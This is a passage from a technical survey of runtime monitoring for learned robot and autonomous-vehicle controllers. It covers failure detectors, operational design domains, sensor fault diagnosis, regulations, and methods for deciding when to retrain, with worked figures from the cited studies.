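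They tested the detectors under further changes, including new objects, clutter, different lighting and new starting positions. The table gives F1 scores averaged over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The second column gives the score for a monitor that raises an alarm on every run.

| Policy | Always alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
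| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, with larger gains on the real arm. But with π0 on the real arm, its F1 was still well below that of a monitor that always raises an alarm. Such a monitor would be useless in practice because it would stop every good run, but F1 doesn't count good runs that are correctly left to continue. At a 5% target, F1 on that arm was 0.24 for SAFECAST and 0.15 for SAFE. More than half of the test runs failed, so both detectors must have missed most of the failures.

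A shortage of data probably contributed. For π0 on the real arm, Rajaprakash and colleagues had only 14 successful calibration runs under the original conditions, fewer than the 19 that a 5% target requires. They had 9 more from the changed conditions. Monitors are hardest to calibrate for the robots that most need them, because a policy that often fails yields few successful runs.

Calibrating on changed conditions can also raise the threshold too far, because the monitor has to let through a wider range of good runs. In simulation with OpenVLA, SAFECAST did worse than SAFE at a 2% target (0.77 against 0.84) but better at 10% and above. Using the changed conditions for training but not for calibration raised the score at the 2% target to 0.93.

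Some of the extra data can come from a simulator. A detector trained in simulation, with real runs used only for calibration, reached an F1 of 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for one that used only real runs. But when Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled all the variations they had devised, the detector generally did worse than it did with only extra objects and reworded instructions.

The engineer therefore has to guess which changes the robot will meet, and the monitor may still fail under others. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts. If the robot is moved to a different kitchen, the engineer can't rely on a 5% false-alarm rate until they have checked it on new runs there.

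## Recognising the limits of an autonomous vehicle

An engineer can recalibrate a robot arm's monitor when the arm moves to another kitchen, but a car meets new streets, weather and traffic all day. Its makers therefore specify in advance the conditions in which it may drive itself, called its operational design domain. For one robotaxi, these might be mapped city streets, speeds up to 80 km/h and any weather short of heavy snow. According to *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023), the vehicle has to operate safely inside this domain, detect when its conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state.

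A vehicle reaches that state through a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop with as little danger as possible when it can't continue and nobody takes over. It might pull onto the hard shoulder, or brake gently in its lane with the hazard lights on. This manoeuvre is the vehicle's equivalent of a trusted controller, but it has risks too, since a car stopped in a freeway lane is an obstacle and one with failing sensors may not be able to find the shoulder.

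Checking whether a vehicle is inside its domain is harder than writing the domain down. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers mostly use machine learning where they can't fully specify the operating conditions. Nobody can list everything a pedestrian might look like, so a network learns from examples. Some monitors therefore check broad conditions, such as the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, while others check whether the data entering a network resemble its training data. The European aviation regulator applies the term "domain" to a single learned component. By that definition, a car's pedestrian detector can be outside its domain while the car is still inside its own.

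### Rules for maps, weather and sensors

The simplest check compares the car's position with a boundary on a map. It works well for a city limit, but a map can't show roadworks that began this morning.

Weather and traffic rules need more information. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) expresses Chinese traffic law as formulas and checks them while Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, drives a simulated car. One formula requires fog lights and hazard lights whenever fog reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another requires a car within 2 m of a stop line or junction at a red light to slow to below 0.5 m/s within three seconds, unless it is turning right. The law contains no such numbers, so people had to choose them to make it testable.

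REDriver applies the formulas to the path the car is planning to take. It calculates how close the plan comes to breaking each rule, and if the margin is too small, it changes the plan as little as it can. The car's lights are not part of the planned path, so a further check examines the commands just before the car carries them out. REDriver made violations significantly less likely in situations designed to provoke them. But it assumes that the sensor data are accurate. If the car mistakes a red light for a green one, its plan and commands can pass every check and the car can still drive through the junction.

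Other rules therefore test the sensors and the programs that interpret them. A car can estimate its own motion by matching features between successive scans from its lidar, a laser scanner. Too few features make the estimate unreliable, so a monitor can count them. It can also reject any estimate that implies a movement the car could not physically make.

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) checks whether detected objects behave plausibly from one camera frame to the next. If the detector is more than 80% confident of an object away from the edges of the image, the same object should appear in the previous frame with at least 70% confidence. The box around an object should also overlap its previous box by at least 30%. These rules catch a cyclist who is detected only intermittently, but not one who is never detected. Checking the first rule took about 14 microseconds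 with five objects and 540 with ten, so computing time rises steeply in a crowded street. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only computing time, so their tests don't show how often the rules were right.

### Finding the faulty sensor

A second sensor can reveal an object that the first one misses. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) used comparisons between sensors to test hand-designed and learned monitors on the same driving software, Apollo version 7, in a simulator.

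The simulated car looked for obstacles with a lidar, a radar and a front camera. A separate program listed the obstacles that each sensor detected, and a fourth program merged the three lists. Each of the four lists could contain three faults:

- a missing obstacle, or a "ghost" that isn't there;
- an obstacle more than 2.5 m from its true position;
- an obstacle of the wrong class, such as a cyclist labelled as a car.

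Each program could also be faulty itself, which makes 16 possible faults. The four lists form six pairs, and the monitor ran three tests on each pair, a total of 18 tests every 0.3 seconds. One test counted the obstacles in the area that both sensors could see and failed if the counts differed. The other two matched the obstacles in the two lists and compared their positions and classes.

A failed test shows that something is wrong, but not which list is at fault. Tests can also pass when there is a fault, because two sensors can miss the same pedestrian. Antonante and colleagues therefore drew a diagnostic graph, a network that links every possible fault to the tests it could affect, and compared several ways of inferring the faults from the test results.

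The crudest baseline reported every fault linked to a failed test. A better baseline used the designer's predefined reliability ranking, which put radar first, followed by the merged list, the lidar and the camera. When two lists disagreed, it treated the lower-ranked one as faulty. The deterministic method looked for the smallest set of faults that could explain all the failed tests.

The probabilistic method, called a factor graph, learned from examples how often each test catches a fault and how often it gives a false alarm. For each test, it used the formula

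P(pass) = product over the linked faults of (1 − *d*) if the fault is present, or (1 − *a*) if it is absent,

where *d* is the chance that the test detects that fault and *a* is the chance of a false alarm. It then searched for the most probable combination of faults.

In an example with only the camera, lidar and radar lists, there is one test for each pair, *d* is 0.9, *a* is 0.02, and each list is faulty 5% of the time. If the camera disagrees with both of the others, and they agree with each other, a camera fault is about 27 times as likely as no fault and about 1,800 times as likely as simultaneous faults in the lidar and radar. But if only the camera and lidar disagree, and the radar agrees with both, the most likely explanation is a false alarm, which is about eight times as likely as a camera fault.

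The last family consisted of four graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of the diagnostic graph and learn directly which faults are present.

Antonante and colleagues built ten scenarios to stress the sensors. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck. In another, an overturned truck blocked the lane, as in a real crash in Taiwan. In a third, a car ahead swerved to reveal a stationary one. In two more, a car cut in from the left or the right. In the other five, a pedestrian followed a school bus into a junction, a stopped car blocked the way, a car pulled out beyond a row of traffic cones, a cyclist crossed at a junction, or two turkeys walked into the road. The scenarios were set at different times of day, some in rain or fog.

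The runs produced 1,650 snapshots of the test results. The researchers used 1,320 of them for training and 165 for the final test. They also tried pairs of successive snapshots, so the monitor could use changes over time. In the table, "identification" is the percentage of correct judgements about individual faults, and "detection" is the percentage of correct judgements about whether there was any fault.

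| Method | Identification, one snapshot | Identification, two snapshots | Detection, one snapshot | Detection, two snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame everything | 84.9 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 85.3 |
| Reliability ranking | 92.4 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 85.3 |
| Deterministic | 91.1 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 93.3 |
| Factor graph | 93.3 | 93.6 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Neural network, GCN | 92.3 | 91.8 | 71.8 | 80.1 |
| Neural network, GCNII | 87.6 | 92.6 | 68.5 | 78.8 |
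| Neural network, GIN | 91.9 | 93.2 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| Neural network, GraphSAGE | 92.8 | 92.7 | 76.7 | 79.1 |

The factor graph was narrowly the best at identifying faults. Across 165 snapshots and 16 faults, it got about 24 more of the 2,640 judgements right than the hand-written ranking did. Snapshots taken 0.3 seconds apart resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than it looks. The paper's text gives the factor graph's overall accuracy as 96.72%, but its table shows that this figure covers only the faults in the lists.

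The percentages are high partly because most of the 16 faults are absent at any given moment. Of the faults the factor graph reported, 85% were real, but it found only 67% of the faults that were present. For GraphSAGE, the figures were 87% and 61%. The baselines found more faults but also raised many more false alarms.

The simple methods were better at detection because they raised an alarm as soon as any test failed. The factor graph sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm, as in the example above. Its detection figure is also an average of two scores, one for verdicts based on the lists and one for verdicts based on the programs that produced them. On the lists alone it scored 88.5%, almost the same as the simple methods. In this test, the learned methods would therefore offer little to an engineer who only needs to know when to slow down, but they are more useful for deciding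 which sensor to stop trusting.

Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many simultaneous faults the deterministic method is guaranteed to identify. The number is five if every test fails whenever one of its linked faults is present. It falls to three if a test may pass when all its linked faults are present, as when two sensors miss the same pedestrian, and to zero if a test may pass whenever any fault is present. Their experiments used the last assumption because it is the easiest to meet in practice, so the deterministic method was not guaranteed to identify any faults.

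They offer a statistical bound for the learned methods. With probability 1 − *δ*, the expected number of mistakes per snapshot is at most

average mistakes on the sample + *N* × √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*),

where *N* is the number of possible faults and *n* the number of snapshots. The factor graph made about 1.1 mistakes per test snapshot. With 16 faults, 165 snapshots and 95% confidence, the second term adds another 1.7. The bound also assumes that the snapshots are independent and that future driving resembles the sample, which is the assumption that fails when a car leaves its domain.

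### How much warning the car had

In another scenario, not used in training, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, so the comparison between them failed, and the factor graph correctly identified the camera as the source of the fault 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and could brake at 6 m/s², so it needed only 1.4 seconds to stop.

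The alarm then stopped for a while because the deer had moved out of the radar's view and into the lidar's. The lidar and the camera both missed it, so their lists agreed. The alarm returned when the radar detected the deer again. A car that sped back up as soon as the alarm stopped would have lost part of the benefit of the warning, which is another reason to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it.

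In ten more runs of this scenario, in different light and weather, the monitor gave an average of 7.54 seconds' warning and raised no false alarms. However, it was not connected to the brakes, and Antonante and colleagues left the choice of response to later work. The trial shows that there was time to stop, but it did not test whether a car with this monitor would stop safely.

For every method, the designer had to supply a list of possible faults, the 18 tests, the 2.5 m tolerance and the links between programs and their lists. The crudest baseline needed nothing more. The ranking also needed a judgement about which sensors to trust, and the deterministic method needed an assumption about how the tests behave. The factor graph and the neural networks needed snapshots labelled with the true faults, and the networks also needed choices about their structure and training. These labels can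 be generated automatically in a simulator, where the position of every obstacle is known, but on a real road somebody has to identify the true faults another way. Computing time hardly affects the choice of method, since every method except GCNII took less than 4 milliseconds per snapshot.

These results date from 2022 and come from one version of one program in simulation. Later comparisons have mostly tested instead how well a monitor can learn to predict that a vehicle is about to become unsafe.

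### Learning the boundary from simulated failures

The designers of a learned component often know what the whole vehicle must do but not under which conditions the component will fail. They can look for those conditions in a simulator. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the plane is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. The team did not know which images the network had been trained on, so they had to find its limits by observing its behaviour.

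1. The engineer describes the possible conditions in a short program. In the TaxiNet example, the time runs from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and it rains in a third of the runs. The plane starts up to 8 m from the centreline and points up to 30 degrees away from it.

2. The simulator draws conditions from these ranges and runs the plane in each. The search can concentrate on conditions similar to those that have already brought the plane close to failure.

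3. A rule for the whole system labels the outcome. For example, a run might fail if the plane is more than 2.5 m from the centreline for more than ten time steps.

4. The engineer discards everything the monitor could not measure reliably in service. The time of day and the weather are suitable inputs. The camera images may not be, because the network that reads them is the component in doubt.

5. The software cuts each run into short windows and labels each window by what happened a few steps later. This look-ahead has to be long enough for the trusted controller, or a human pilot, to take over.

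6. A learning algorithm finds a rule that separates the safe windows from the unsafe ones. If identical windows have different labels, the engineer first has to decide how to treat them.

The length of the window matters. TaxiNet may briefly misjudge the plane's position when the plane crosses a small patch of skid marks and then recover, but a long stretch of them could take the plane off the runway. A monitor that considers only the current image can't tell these cases apart. An invented example of a learned rule is "hand over if rain is above 50% and there have been skid marks for the last five seconds". An engineer can read such a rule, judge whether it makes sense, and test it on new runs.

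Some learned rules are longer. In *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans chose decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, because they are easy to understand and quick to train. But in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) report that earlier work with this method produced trees with hundreds of nodes, which are hard to interpret.

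Nesterini and colleagues instead learn short formulas in signal temporal logic, which engineers also use to write rules by hand. The engineer chooses which kinds of formula are allowed and how long they may be. The software starts with a random formula, fits its numbers to the simulated runs, and then changes it repeatedly. At first it often accepts changes that make the formula worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor one, but it accepts fewer of these changes as the search goes on. It repeats the search several times and combines the resulting formulas, taking into account how clearly each one is satisfied or broken. In two automated-driving studies, these combinations were more accurate than existing methods and still short enough to read.

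The engineer also sets separate penalties for misses and false alarms, so the search can allow several false alarms to avoid one miss. These penalties have a large effect because unsafe runs are rare.

No formula can be perfect, however much data is used to learn it. The simulator has the true distance to the car ahead, but the monitor has only sensor readings, and the same readings can come from a safe situation or a dangerous one. Nesterini and colleagues note that a monitor that rejected every set of readings that could accompany a violation would usually reject most readings, so the car would hardly ever drive itself.

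Giving the monitor a model of how situations develop can help with this ambiguity. Skurka and colleagues' monitor learns a range for the probability of each change of state. They compared it with a regression and a neural network with conformal prediction, both of which learn risk directly from recorded readings. On simulated aircraft landings, pairs of robots and a board game, their monitor came closest to the best estimates possible from the readings and rarely underestimated the risk. The two direct methods were considerably less accurate.

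The improvement made monitoring slower. In one robot test, the model-based monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, while the regression took 0.003 milliseconds. The model-based monitor's accuracy also depended on including the right variables in its list of possible states. On the two largest problems, with 10,760 and 21,520 states, every method was far from the best possible estimate, and a busy junction has many more possible states. None of the tests involved a car, so they don't show which method would best recognise the edge of a robotaxi's domain.

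### Both errors on real streets

A vehicle that doesn't detect that it is leaving its domain continues where it should not. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that on November 11 California barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from freeways after several of its driverless cars entered a construction closure. Such a detection failure would be expected to have this result, but the result doesn't show how the cars' monitors work or whether they failed. A car can also enter a closure because it recognises the roadworks but chooses the wrong path through them, or because its map lacks the closure.

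Too much caution can hold up traffic. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go on. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, which delayed some of the answers and added to the congestion.

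Asking for help is sensible when one car meets a broken traffic light, but it works less well when the same change affects a whole fleet at once. Suppose that 1,000 cars each send a request every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The company needs just over four people to keep up. If a power cut makes every car send a request every ten minutes, it needs 50 people at once. The company can't predict this surge from a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary days, because the cars' requests are then mostly independent of one another.

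### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-type roads while a driver stays available. The car must detect every situation that requires returning control to the driver, including the end of its operating domain. It must also detect weather that shortens its sensors' range and respond, for example by slowing down or handing over control. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car waits at least ten seconds after the request before beginning a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which it aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

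For an exit that the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the request early enough to stop before it gets there. At 60 km/h, the original speed limit for such systems, the car must look about 200 m ahead, because it covers 167 m in ten seconds and another 35 m while braking. At 130 km/h, which a later amendment allows, it must look about 520 m ahead. A map can show the end of a motorway from that distance much more dependably than a camera can. For an unforeseeable exit, the regulation requires the request as soon as the car detects the problem.

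A fully automated vehicle can't rely on a driver in the same way. The European Union's 2022 rules for such vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require the vehicle to detect when a condition of its domain no longer holds, to anticipate leaving that domain where it can, and to carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre when it can't continue.

In the United States, individual states have written many of the detailed rules. California's 2018 rules for putting driverless cars into service required the manufacturer to declare the car's operating domain, certify that the car could not drive itself outside that domain, and describe how the car would reach a safe stop.

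All three sets of rules state what the vehicle must achieve and leave the method to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can use a hand-written weather limit, a comparison between sensors or a rule learned from simulated failures, provided it can show that the method works. None of the rules limit how often the component that detects an exit may miss one or raise a false alarm, so the manufacturer has to choose those rates and defend them to the regulator.

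## Deciding when to re-learn

A robotaxi that stops at the edge of its domain is safe for the moment, but it will stop there again unless someone changes its map, rules or policy. Re-learning is usually the most demanding of these remedies. Dai and colleagues' two-legged robot, for example, needed half an hour of new data to cross the oily sheet. The robot may also have to stop work while it learns, and it may get worse at tasks it could already do.

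An alarm alone does not justify re-learning, because the same alarm can have different causes. Suppose a warehouse robot starts to drift twice as far from its path as usual. If somebody has just bumped into it, the drift will be gone in a few seconds, and a model learned from those seconds would be wrong. If a wheel sensor has come loose, re-learning would fit the robot's behaviour to false readings, and the robot would have to re-learn again after the repair. But if the warehouse has a new, smoother floor, the drift will continue until the robot learns to drive on it.

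Some systems, such as Phan and colleagues' simulated rover, retrain their policy whenever the backup controller takes over. This is reasonable in a simulation where every takeover comes from a mistake by the policy, but on a real robot, a loose sensor or a careless passer-by can also trigger a takeover.

### The metacognitive loop

In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) made an early attempt to choose between responses. Their loop has three steps: note a departure from expectations, assess the problem, and guide a response into effect. They argue that a machine should mainly monitor its own performance, because the world is too large to model and many changes in it don't affect the task. In one of their examples, a driverless vehicle in a desert race ran into a fence its sensors could not detect, and kept trying to drive forward until people shut it down to save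 its motors. Checking whether it was moving forward as expected would have revealed the problem without a fence detector.

They tested the loop on a simulated learner in an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the reward each move will lead to and updates it after every move. It made 5% of its moves at random, to keep exploring. After 10,000 moves, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards and let the learner continue for another 10,000. They tried 22 changes, 20 times each. In a mild one, rewards of 19 and 21 swapped places. In the most severe, a reward of 10 swapped places with a penalty of 10.

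Ordinary Q-learning eventually adapts to such changes because it never stops learning, but it did worse after more severe changes. Anderson and colleagues added several triggers to it. The simplest discarded the table and started again if the expected reward failed to arrive three times in a row. A more sensitive trigger also did this if a reward took three times as long as expected to arrive, or if the average reward fell to 85% of its expected value. Two others used the same signs but kept the table and raised the share of random moves to 80%. One kept the share at 80% for 2,000 moves, while the other lowered it steadily back to 5% over the same period.

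The most elaborate trigger graded the problem before responding. A long wait or a drop in performance scored 2 points. An unexpected reward scored between 1 and 4, with the highest scores for a penalty that had become a reward or a valuable reward that had become a penalty. After three detections, the learner added up the points. If the total was above 7, it started again. Otherwise, it raised the share of random moves by 10 percentage points for each point scored. Three long waits, for example, score 6 points and raise the share by 60 percentage points. If one of those waits is replaced by a valuable reward that has become a penalty, the total is 8 and the learner starts again. After each response, the learner waited 2,000 moves before making another, to give the first time to work.

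The table gives the reward per move as a share of the best possible, averaged over all the changes.

| Response to a change | All moves after the change | Last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Q-learning) | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Start again, simple trigger | 0.545 | – |
| Start again, sensitive trigger | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Explore, constant 80% | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Explore, falling from 80% | 0.526 | 0.66 |
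| Graded response | 0.567 | – |

The graded response did 7% better than ordinary Q-learning on average. Starting again helped after severe changes but did harm after mild ones, because the learner threw away a table that was still nearly right. The sensitive trigger reacted sooner to severe changes but overreacted to minor fluctuations, and in some runs the learner went through three or four policies. Exploration scores poorly over the whole period because random moves bring little reward, but the learner that explored most was doing best by the end. A robot that will work for years on a new floor therefore has more reason to explore than one that will be there for an hour.

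After some severe changes, the graded response did worse than the sensitive trigger, which always started from scratch. This happened because a learner that has learned to avoid a corner seldom detects that the penalty there has become a reward, so it tends to underestimate the change.

None of these results show that the loop can recognise a passing disturbance. Every change lasted until the end of the run, and the rewards had no random variation, so an unexpected reward was always a sign of a real change. On a robot, Anderson and colleagues expect some false detections, and they give a condition for when the loop is still worthwhile:

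*D* × *V* > *F* × *I*,

where *D* is the number of real changes detected, *V* the average benefit of responding to one, *F* the number of false detections and *I* the average cost of responding to one. If a robot meets one real change a month, and re-learning then saves 20 hours of poor work, the robot can tolerate up to ten false detections a month that cost two hours each. The condition also explains why a mild response suits a noisy sensor, since a lower *I* allows a higher *F*.

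### Event-triggered learning

Rules such as "three times in a row" and "85% of the expected value" give the engineer no way to predict how many false detections to expect. Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control*, replace them with a threshold derived from probability theory. They consider two machines that share a wireless network and want to send as few messages as possible:

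1. Both machines use the same model to predict how the sender will move.
2. The sender compares the prediction with its actual state. When the difference reaches a set limit, it sends the actual state, and both machines continue their predictions from there.
3. The sender records the time between messages. It also simulates the model many times to work out how long this time should be on average if the model is right.
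4. If the observed average differs from the model's average by a threshold *κ* or more, the sender carries out a learning experiment, fits a new model to the data and shares it with the receiver.

Every message resets the prediction error to zero, so the times between messages are independent of one another. This makes it possible to use Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from 1963 about averages of independent quantities. If the model is right and no time can exceed *τ*ₘₐₓ, the probability that the average of *n* times differs from its expected value by *κ* or more is at most

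2 exp(−2*nκ*² / *τ*ₘₐₓ²).

Setting this equal to the allowed error rate *α* and solving for *κ* gives the threshold:

*κ* = *τ*ₘₐₓ × √(ln(2/*α*) / 2*n*).

Suppose the sender waits at most 1 s between messages, averages the last 100 waiting times and allows a 5% chance of error. Then ln(2/0.05) is 3.69, and the threshold is the square root of 3.69/200, or 0.136 s. If the model predicts an average of 0.40 s, an observed average of 0.25 s triggers learning because the difference is 0.15 s, while an observed average of 0.30 s does not.

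This threshold assumes that the sender knows the model's average exactly, but in practice it has to estimate it from simulations. The 2018 paper allowed for this with a much looser bound, which gives a threshold of 0.296 s in the same example, so a difference of 0.15 s would not trigger learning. Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning*, derived a tighter one:

*κ* = *τ*ₘₐₓ × √((*n* + *m*) ln(2/*α*) / 2*nm*),

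where *m* is the number of simulated times. With 10,000 simulated times the threshold is 0.136 s again, but with only 100 it is 0.192 s. A better bound also means faster detection. To establish a difference of 0.15 s, the exact bound needs 82 messages, which take about 20 seconds to arrive, while the 2018 bound needs 390, or about 98 seconds. A difference half as large needs four times as many messages under either bound.

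The 5% applies to a single comparison. A sender that repeats the comparison after every message has many chances to err, so Solowjow and colleagues also require the difference to persist for some time. They published one run of a physical test, in which a cart balanced a pole. They averaged the times between messages over 60 seconds, set the threshold by hand slightly below the value from their theorem, and required the average to stay past it for 120 seconds. Four minutes into the run, they put weights on top of the pole, and the messages became more frequent. After the 120 seconds had passed, the cart learned a new model, and the observed times then matched the predicted ones well.

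Comparing averages can also miss a bad model. In one simulation, Solowjow and Trimpe combined a wrong estimate of the system's stability with a wrong estimate of its noise, so that the two errors cancelled out in the average. The trigger didn't fire, although the correct model would have halved the number of messages. They therefore compare the whole distributions as well. For each time *t*, this trigger compares the share of observed times shorter than *t* with the share the model predicts, and it uses the largest difference. With 100 observations and a 5% error rate, a difference of 13.6 percentage points triggers learning. This version detected the bad model, and it doesn't need a maximum time.

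### Triggering on the cost of control

For most robots, messages matter less than how well they move. *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control* (Schlüter, Solowjow and Trimpe, 2019) therefore monitors the cost of control, which is the sum of the squared deviations from the target and the squared motor effort over the last 200 time steps. A model of the machine predicts a probability distribution for this cost. If the observed cost is implausibly high or low under that distribution, the machine learns a new model and computes a new controller from it.

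Hoeffding's inequality suits this signal poorly. The cost has no natural maximum, so the engineer has to assume one, and a cautious assumption makes the threshold very wide. Successive costs also depend on one another, so the trigger has to skip data between samples. Schlüter and colleagues instead use a Chernoff bound, which accounts for the whole predicted distribution, including the dependence between time steps.

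On a simulated system that changed at random every 10,000 steps, the Hoeffding trigger needed a window of 2,400 steps and a permitted error rate of 25% to work at all. It detected three of four changes, after 435, 1,838 and 2,480 steps. The Chernoff trigger, with a permitted error rate of 1%, detected all four within 50 to 280 steps. In a test with 397,636 changes over almost four billion steps, the Chernoff trigger misfired at a rate below 0.01% and took longest to detect the smallest changes.

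Even that misfire rate could be too high for a robot. At 500 checks a second, one error in 10,000 checks is a false alarm every 20 seconds. In a physical test on a rotating arm that balances a pendulum, Schlüter and colleagues therefore required the cost to stay outside its limits for 10 seconds before re-learning. The cost covers only 0.4 seconds of data, so nearly all of the delay came from this hand-set rule. The delay does little harm here because the pendulum stays up in the meantime, but it would be disastrous in a switch to a trusted controller.

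The experiment started with a slightly wrong model of the pendulum. The cost rose above its limit, dipped back below it at 7.8 seconds, then rose again and stayed high, so learning began at 17.8 seconds. The new controller roughly halved the cost. The trigger also detected the change when a weight was attached to the pendulum about six minutes into the run.

Learning was harder than detection. To collect useful data, the system had to shake the pendulum with a signal strong enough to reveal its dynamics but not so strong that it pushed the arm past its limits, and finding such a signal took careful tuning. The trigger easily detected when the base was tilted by a degree or more, but the learning method could not deal with the tilt, because a tilted pendulum needs a constant push to balance upright. A correct decision to re-learn is therefore of little use if the new conditions don't fit the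 kind of model the robot can learn.

Waiting 10 or 120 seconds rules out most bumps and gusts of wind, but not a loose sensor, which will still be loose two minutes later. To detect a loose sensor, a robot needs separate evidence, such as the comparisons between sensors that Antonante and colleagues used to find faults in a simulated car. It makes sense to run these checks during the waiting time, before the robot starts learning from data that may be false.

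### Retraining a policy where it is unsure

Learning a new model of a pendulum takes seconds of data, but a VLA usually learns from human demonstrations, often dozens per task. The engineer therefore has to decide which situations are worth demonstrating as well as when to retrain. A robot from the Technical University of Munich uses its own uncertainty to guide both decisions. According to the press release *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (Technische Universität München, November 2026), the robot stops when its uncertainty is high, a researcher works through the movement with it, and the team retrains the policy on these cases. The release reports that this reduces training by up to 20%.

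*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty. A policy may be uncertain because two movements are equally good, such as passing a cup on the left or the right, and more demonstrations would not change that. It may also be uncertain because it was trained on too few demonstrations of the situation. Retraining is likely to help only in the second case.

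To measure the lack of data, Römer and colleagues train at least two copies of the policy independently on the same demonstrations. At each step from random noise to a finished movement, a copy outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which to change the candidate movement. The uncertainty score is the average over the steps of

*s*/(1 − *s*) × ‖*v*₁ − *v*₂‖²,

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two copies' velocities for the same candidate and *s* is the fraction of the way from noise to finished movement. A disagreement halfway through has a weight of 1, and one at nine tenths of the way has a weight of 9. If both copies have learned that the arm can go left or right around the cup, their velocities agree and the score stays low. Where the demonstrations leave the behaviour open, the copies tend to differ.

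Their retraining method, SAVE, selects the tasks and starting positions with the highest scores for demonstration, then retrains the policy. On three real tasks, it raised the final average success rate from 39% to 47% with a fixed number of demonstrations. This gain is useful, but it doesn't directly support the figure in the press release, which is about achieving the same results with less training.

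The closest published figure for a saving comes from another group's paper, *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026), which reports that SAVE needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than rival methods on the simulated LIBERO tasks. The press release's figure of "up to 20%" is similar in size, but it is a maximum rather than a minimum. Neither figure accounts for training a second policy, which has to be retrained in every round along with the one the robot uses.

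Keller and colleagues avoid that cost by using a single policy. They store the features that the policy computed for its training demonstrations and measure how well these cover a new observation. With a single stored observation at distance *d*, the score is approximately

1 − exp(−*d*²/*ℓ*²),

where *ℓ* is a length that sets how quickly familiarity fades. The score is 0 at the stored observation, 0.63 at a distance of *ℓ* and 0.98 at 2*ℓ*. A new demonstration lowers the score of similar situations as soon as the engineer adds it to the store. In simulation, this method chose demonstrations about as well as two policies did, and it took up to about 50 times less computing time per score.

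They also show that the usual tests on LIBERO mostly measure whether a score can recognise which tasks have too few demonstrations. The tests are much worse at measuring whether a score can identify difficult starting positions within a task, because the outcome of each attempt depends too much on chance. An engineer can therefore trust such scores more for deciding which task to demonstrate next than for choosing a starting position, such as where to put the cup.

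Separate scores for each camera, the instruction and the arm's position can help identify the cause. If only the wrist camera's images look unfamiliar, somebody should probably clean its lens before recording new demonstrations. If both cameras' images look unfamiliar, the scene itself has more likely changed. Keller and colleagues found that these scores responded to changes in the inputs they covered, but they tested this with deliberate changes in a simulator, not with real camera faults.

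Retraining doesn't help when the problem is an ambiguous instruction. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a vision-language model evaluates several movements that the policy proposes, and conformal prediction calibrates the evaluation. The robot can then ask the user to clarify the instruction, or request retraining if the policy couldn't do the task even with a clear one.

### Adding capacity for a new task

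Retraining a network on a new task changes the connections it uses for old tasks, so it can quickly lose its earlier skills. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same Munich group, avoids this by leaving the original VLA unchanged and adding small networks called adapters. It uses a learned novelty score to determine where new adapters are needed.

For each task it has learned, CLARE keeps a small network in each expandable layer that compresses and rebuilds the layer's features. When people supply demonstrations of a new task, every one of these networks tries to rebuild the new features. Its errors are then put on a common scale:

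*z* = average of (*e* − *μ*)/*σ* over the new data,

where *e* is the error on the new data, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the errors on the task that the network learned from. If an old task had a mean error of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the new task has a mean error of 4, *z* is 4. When *z* exceeds a threshold *γ* for every earlier task, the layer gets a new adapter. Otherwise it reuses the adapter of the most similar task. During work, the robot uses the adapter whose network rebuilds the current features best, so nobody has to tell it which task it is doing.

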